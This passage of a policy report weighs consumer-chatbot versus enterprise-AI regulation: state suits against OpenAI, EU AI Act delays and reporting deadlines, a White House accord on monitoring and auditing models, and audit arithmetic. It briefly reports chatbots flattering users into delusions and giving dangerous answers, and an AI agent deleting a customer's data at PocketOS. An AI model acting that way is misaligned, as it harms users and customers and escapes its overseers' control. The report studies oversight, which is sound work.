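Referring users to a crisis line may not be enough. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before he died. The duty to prevent harmful content is more demanding, but the law leaves most of the details to the company. As passed in 2025, the law gives no extra protection to a child who successfully pretends to be an adult. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed more bills to protect children online, including new restrictions on chatbots (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

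Other states are relying on older consumer-protection laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety while selling harmful products. The examples include help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

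OpenAI says it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack. In August 2026, it released ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The state suits partly avoid the need to prove causation, which makes the families' suits so difficult. A state can usually win a deception claim by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that a particular person would otherwise have lived. But OpenAI could reduce this legal risk by claiming less about ChatGPT's safety, without making it any safer.

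The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act on both consumer products and enterprise systems. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children, though such an order only gathers information. In 2023 it took enforcement action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, alleging that the chain's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. Consumer law can therefore protect people who never chose to use an AI system, but only if an agency learns what happened to them.

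Product liability is less useful to those people. A new European directive treats software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless, and the injury can be psychological if doctors recognise it. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it wouldn't help a person wrongly refused a loan. It also excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so a company in PocketOS's position couldn't claim either. US courts haven't yet settled whether a chatbot is a product.

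### Europe's enterprise rules now start later

The EU AI Act's main duties on enterprise AI were due to take effect in August 2026. The Act classes a system as high-risk if organisations use it for certain purposes, such as hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must manage its risks, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible.

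In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties to 16 months after that date for high-risk uses and two years after it for high-risk products. The main reasons it gave were that technical standards were late and so were some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. These are real problems, because a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But the delay leaves people exposed to the same systems for longer.

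Some systems may be exempt for much longer than that. If the first unit of a high-risk system reaches the market before the deadline, its maker can keep selling new units without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company therefore has a reason to release a system early and put off a major redesign, even one that would make it safer.

The July amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that software that only assists users or improves performance won't automatically count, provided its failure creates no health or safety risk. That condition matters because software that only informs people can still be dangerous when it fails, as the alarm system did in the 2003 blackout.

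It is less clear when companies must start reporting serious incidents. An online copy of the reporting rule, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, gives 2 August 2026, but *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates. Read literally, the amendment supports the earlier date, because it postponed parts of the Act's third chapter and the reporting rule is in a different chapter. But the postponed parts include the test for whether a system is high-risk. A reporting duty for high-risk systems can hardly bind anyone until that test applies, so the later dates are probably right in practice.

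Once the duty applies, the provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The deadline depends on the harm.

| Incident | Latest time to report after learning of it |
|---|---|
| Widespread breach of EU law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The authority then has seven days to act. According to the law firm Freshfields, an organisation that only uses the system has to make the report itself if it can't reach the provider, for example because the provider hasn't answered within 24 hours. The main duty to report falls on the company that knows the software best, but a hospital or bank will often see the harm first. Under the AI Act, companies report only breaches of fundamental rights for AI in medical devices, because medical-device law already covers deaths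 and injuries.

Europe delayed its consumer rules much less. Its ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent starts on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban covers realistic images of identifiable people. Companies with general image generators not meant for this purpose must still take "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent such images. Lawyers may disagree about whether the ban covers many of Grok's images, because editing a photograph to put someone in a bikini shows more of their body but not their intimate parts.

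Consumer chatbots will also have a more centralised supervisor. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms. Most organisations that use someone else's model are still supervised by national authorities, some of which have barely been set up.

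### Banks, hospitals, planes and power

In 2011, US bank regulators issued their best-known guidance on models, which told banks to keep a list of their models and have people who didn't build a model test and challenge it. They defined a model as a method that turns data into numerical estimates, which describes a credit-scoring model much better than an AI agent that moves money. Each bank also reviews only its own models, so 50 banks could carefully test the same flawed model without learning how many others depend on it.

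Medical devices have stricter rules. US manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, and hospitals must report deaths too. The public can therefore read about injuries involving the TruDi surgical system, though the reports don't establish what caused them. But in 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. This assumes that doctors will, but the radiologists in the breast-scan experiment were much less accurate when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong.

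Aircraft must pass safety certification before they carry passengers, whether or not they use AI. In Europe, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to aviation indirectly, because the officials who write aviation rules must take them into account. The July amendment moved machinery to a similar arrangement, with AI requirements due in machinery law by August 2028. Until then, makers of factory robots must follow general machinery rules that weren't written for learning systems.

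US guidance warns against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial control, but it is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 tells the federal government to work with companies to harden their computer systems, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). This may help against hackers but does little to stop a power company from giving its own AI too much control. The US grid already has mandatory reliability standards, which Congress ordered after the 2003 blackout, so a regulator could add AI limits to them.

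### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company, xAI, signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
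2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord originally set no dates. In early December, the companies promised to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the companies will hire their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump plans to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but a board without legal powers could do little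 if a company ignored it.

The accord covers companies that make the most powerful models, not the organisations that use them. It lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats as risks, and says models should not hack into systems in unintended ways. A serious auditor might therefore have found the mistake that connected Anthropic's tests to the internet. But the accord would not require a benefits agency to check its debts or a hosting company to add an undo option. Character.AI's owner has not signed it.

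### Which side should regulators put first?

The strongest reason to start with consumer products is that families already blame them for deaths, including those of children. A teenager talking to a chatbot at night has no doctor, teacher or colleague checking its replies. Consumer oversight can also protect many people with relatively little work, because a handful of companies control the most popular chatbots. If a regulator persuades OpenAI to fix one dangerous behaviour, about 1.2 billion weekly users could benefit from the next update. Fixing a common mistake in corporate AI could mean changing the practices of thousands of firms.

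People who would prioritise enterprise AI can reply that chatbot companies already face dozens of lawsuits, constant press attention and scrutiny from nine state governments. A patient wrongly refused treatment may not know that an enterprise system was involved. That patient never agreed to use the system and often can't switch to another. If many organisations use systems with the same fault, the harm may be very large before anyone notices.

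Choice separates consumer products from enterprise systems less clearly than it seems to. A 14-year-old who becomes attached to a companion app has not meaningfully consented to its risks, and the Connecticut woman killed by her son never chose the chatbot he used. Having a professional involved helps when that person has time to disagree with the AI's output, but can otherwise give patients and regulators false confidence.

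The disagreement is therefore mostly about evidence. Someone who wants to reduce visible harm will tend to focus on consumer products, although nobody knows how many of the alleged deaths chatbots caused. Someone more worried about hidden harm or rare disasters will focus on enterprise AI, but has to rely more on old cases and theory. Regulators could spend most of their enforcement money on chatbots and use audits to learn how much enterprise harm they are missing.

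### Do firms police themselves?

Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord in similar words. The economic argument for self-policing is reasonable, because a company that loses money when its AI fails has a good reason to prevent failures and understands its own systems better than any official.

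The argument works only if the company bears enough of the loss. Suppose a safety check costs $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of harm a year. A company that would have paid for all the harm comes out $4 million ahead by adding the check. If customers or strangers bear 90% of the harm, the company avoids only $500,000 in losses, so adding the check leaves it $500,000 worse off. In this example, the company has to bear at least 20% of the harm for the check to pay for itself.

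Robodebt and MiDAS were worse still, because the agencies collected money from their mistakes. An insurer that wrongly refuses care can also save money if few patients appeal. Chatbot companies lose users and face lawsuits after a scandal, but a reply that flatters a user into a delusion may keep that user talking. Self-policing is least reliable when an organization gains from the harm, so preventing these harms should be the top priority for oversight.

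Even a company that bears the whole loss can fail to protect itself, as Knight Capital did despite its earlier warning. Managers may underestimate a rare danger or leave the company before it happens. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so it doesn't pay for any harm beyond that amount.

Robotaxis show how a regulator can strengthen the incentive. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of an accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on the robotaxi business the following year. Cruise's rival Waymo has a great deal to lose if its cars start hurting people, partly because the state can take them off the road.

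### Are existing regulators enough?

Sector regulators have advantages over a new AI agency. An aviation inspector knows which failures kill people and can ground a plane whether the fault lies in an AI system, an old program or a loose bolt. A bank supervisor can demand records that a general AI office might not know existed. Creating a separate regulator for every use of AI would duplicate much of this knowledge.

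But the 737 MAX had perhaps the strictest regulator of any case here, and 346 people still died. The FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees. Congress tightened the rules in 2020. The FAA also runs the US air traffic network, so it was partly responsible for supervising itself when that network failed in November 2026.

Other harms have no strong regulator. A doctor needs a licence to give medical advice, but a company needs none to release a general-purpose chatbot that answers the same questions. Often only auditors, ombudsmen and courts oversee the government agencies that judge benefit claims. Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards, and the royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman. Another gap arises when several sectors use the same model, because each regulator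 sees only the part of the problem in its own sector.

Existing regulators are probably enough for medical devices and aircraft if they have staff who understand AI and the independence to act, but they are clearly not enough for chatbots or for automated decisions by government agencies.

### What each measure would have prevented

The next table gives a rough judgement of how four measures would have changed known cases if companies had followed them properly, which is an optimistic assumption.

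| Case | Incident reporting | Limits on what software may do alone | Age protections | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' deaths after chatbot use | Possibly later ones | Little | Possibly | Possibly |
| Adults' delusions | Possibly later ones | Little | No | Possibly |
| Grok's sexual images | Little | Little | Little | Probably most |
| Robodebt | Little | Possibly | No | Probably most |
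| MiDAS | Little | Partly | No | Probably most |
| PocketOS | Possibly | Almost certainly | No | Possibly |
| Knight Capital | Little | Probably most losses | No | Possibly |
| 737 MAX | Possibly the second crash | Possibly both crashes | No | Possibly both crashes |

Limits on an agent's permissions work best when software takes an action that engineers can block, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Requiring a person's approval is a weaker limit, since many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even when staff had some part in them. Permission settings can't stop a chatbot from giving a dangerous answer, because it has permission to answer.

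Incident reporting can help only after someone has been harmed, and it has to be fast. Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April 2026, 11 days before PocketOS did. Even if a rule like the EU's had applied, its 15-day deadline would have let Railway wait until 28 April to report that loss, four days after PocketOS's. Fast reporting isn't enough by itself. The Lion Air crash was public within hours, and the regulator still let the 737 MAX keep flying.

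Age protections might have prevented some of the most distressing cases, including the deaths of users aged 14 to 16. They would not have helped most of the people in the King's College London study, who were adults. They also depend on knowing who is a child. If 10% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were under 18 and an age check correctly identified 90% of them, 12 million children would still get the adult version. If the check also mistook 5% of adults for children, it would restrict 54 million adults. Protections that apply to everyone, such as a model that flatters users less, avoid this problem and could help vulnerable adults too.

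Independent audits work best when a system makes the same mistake often. Most of the fraud findings MiDAS made without human involvement were wrong, so an auditor who checked ten at random would almost certainly have discovered a serious problem. A modest sample of Robodebt's debts would have revealed nearly as much. Rare failures are much harder to find. If a chatbot gives a deadly answer once in 100,000 conversations, an auditor who reads 10,000 random conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing such an answer. Auditors of chatbots should therefore concentrate on conversations that already show signs of danger, and test how the model behaves after hundreds of messages rather than one or two.
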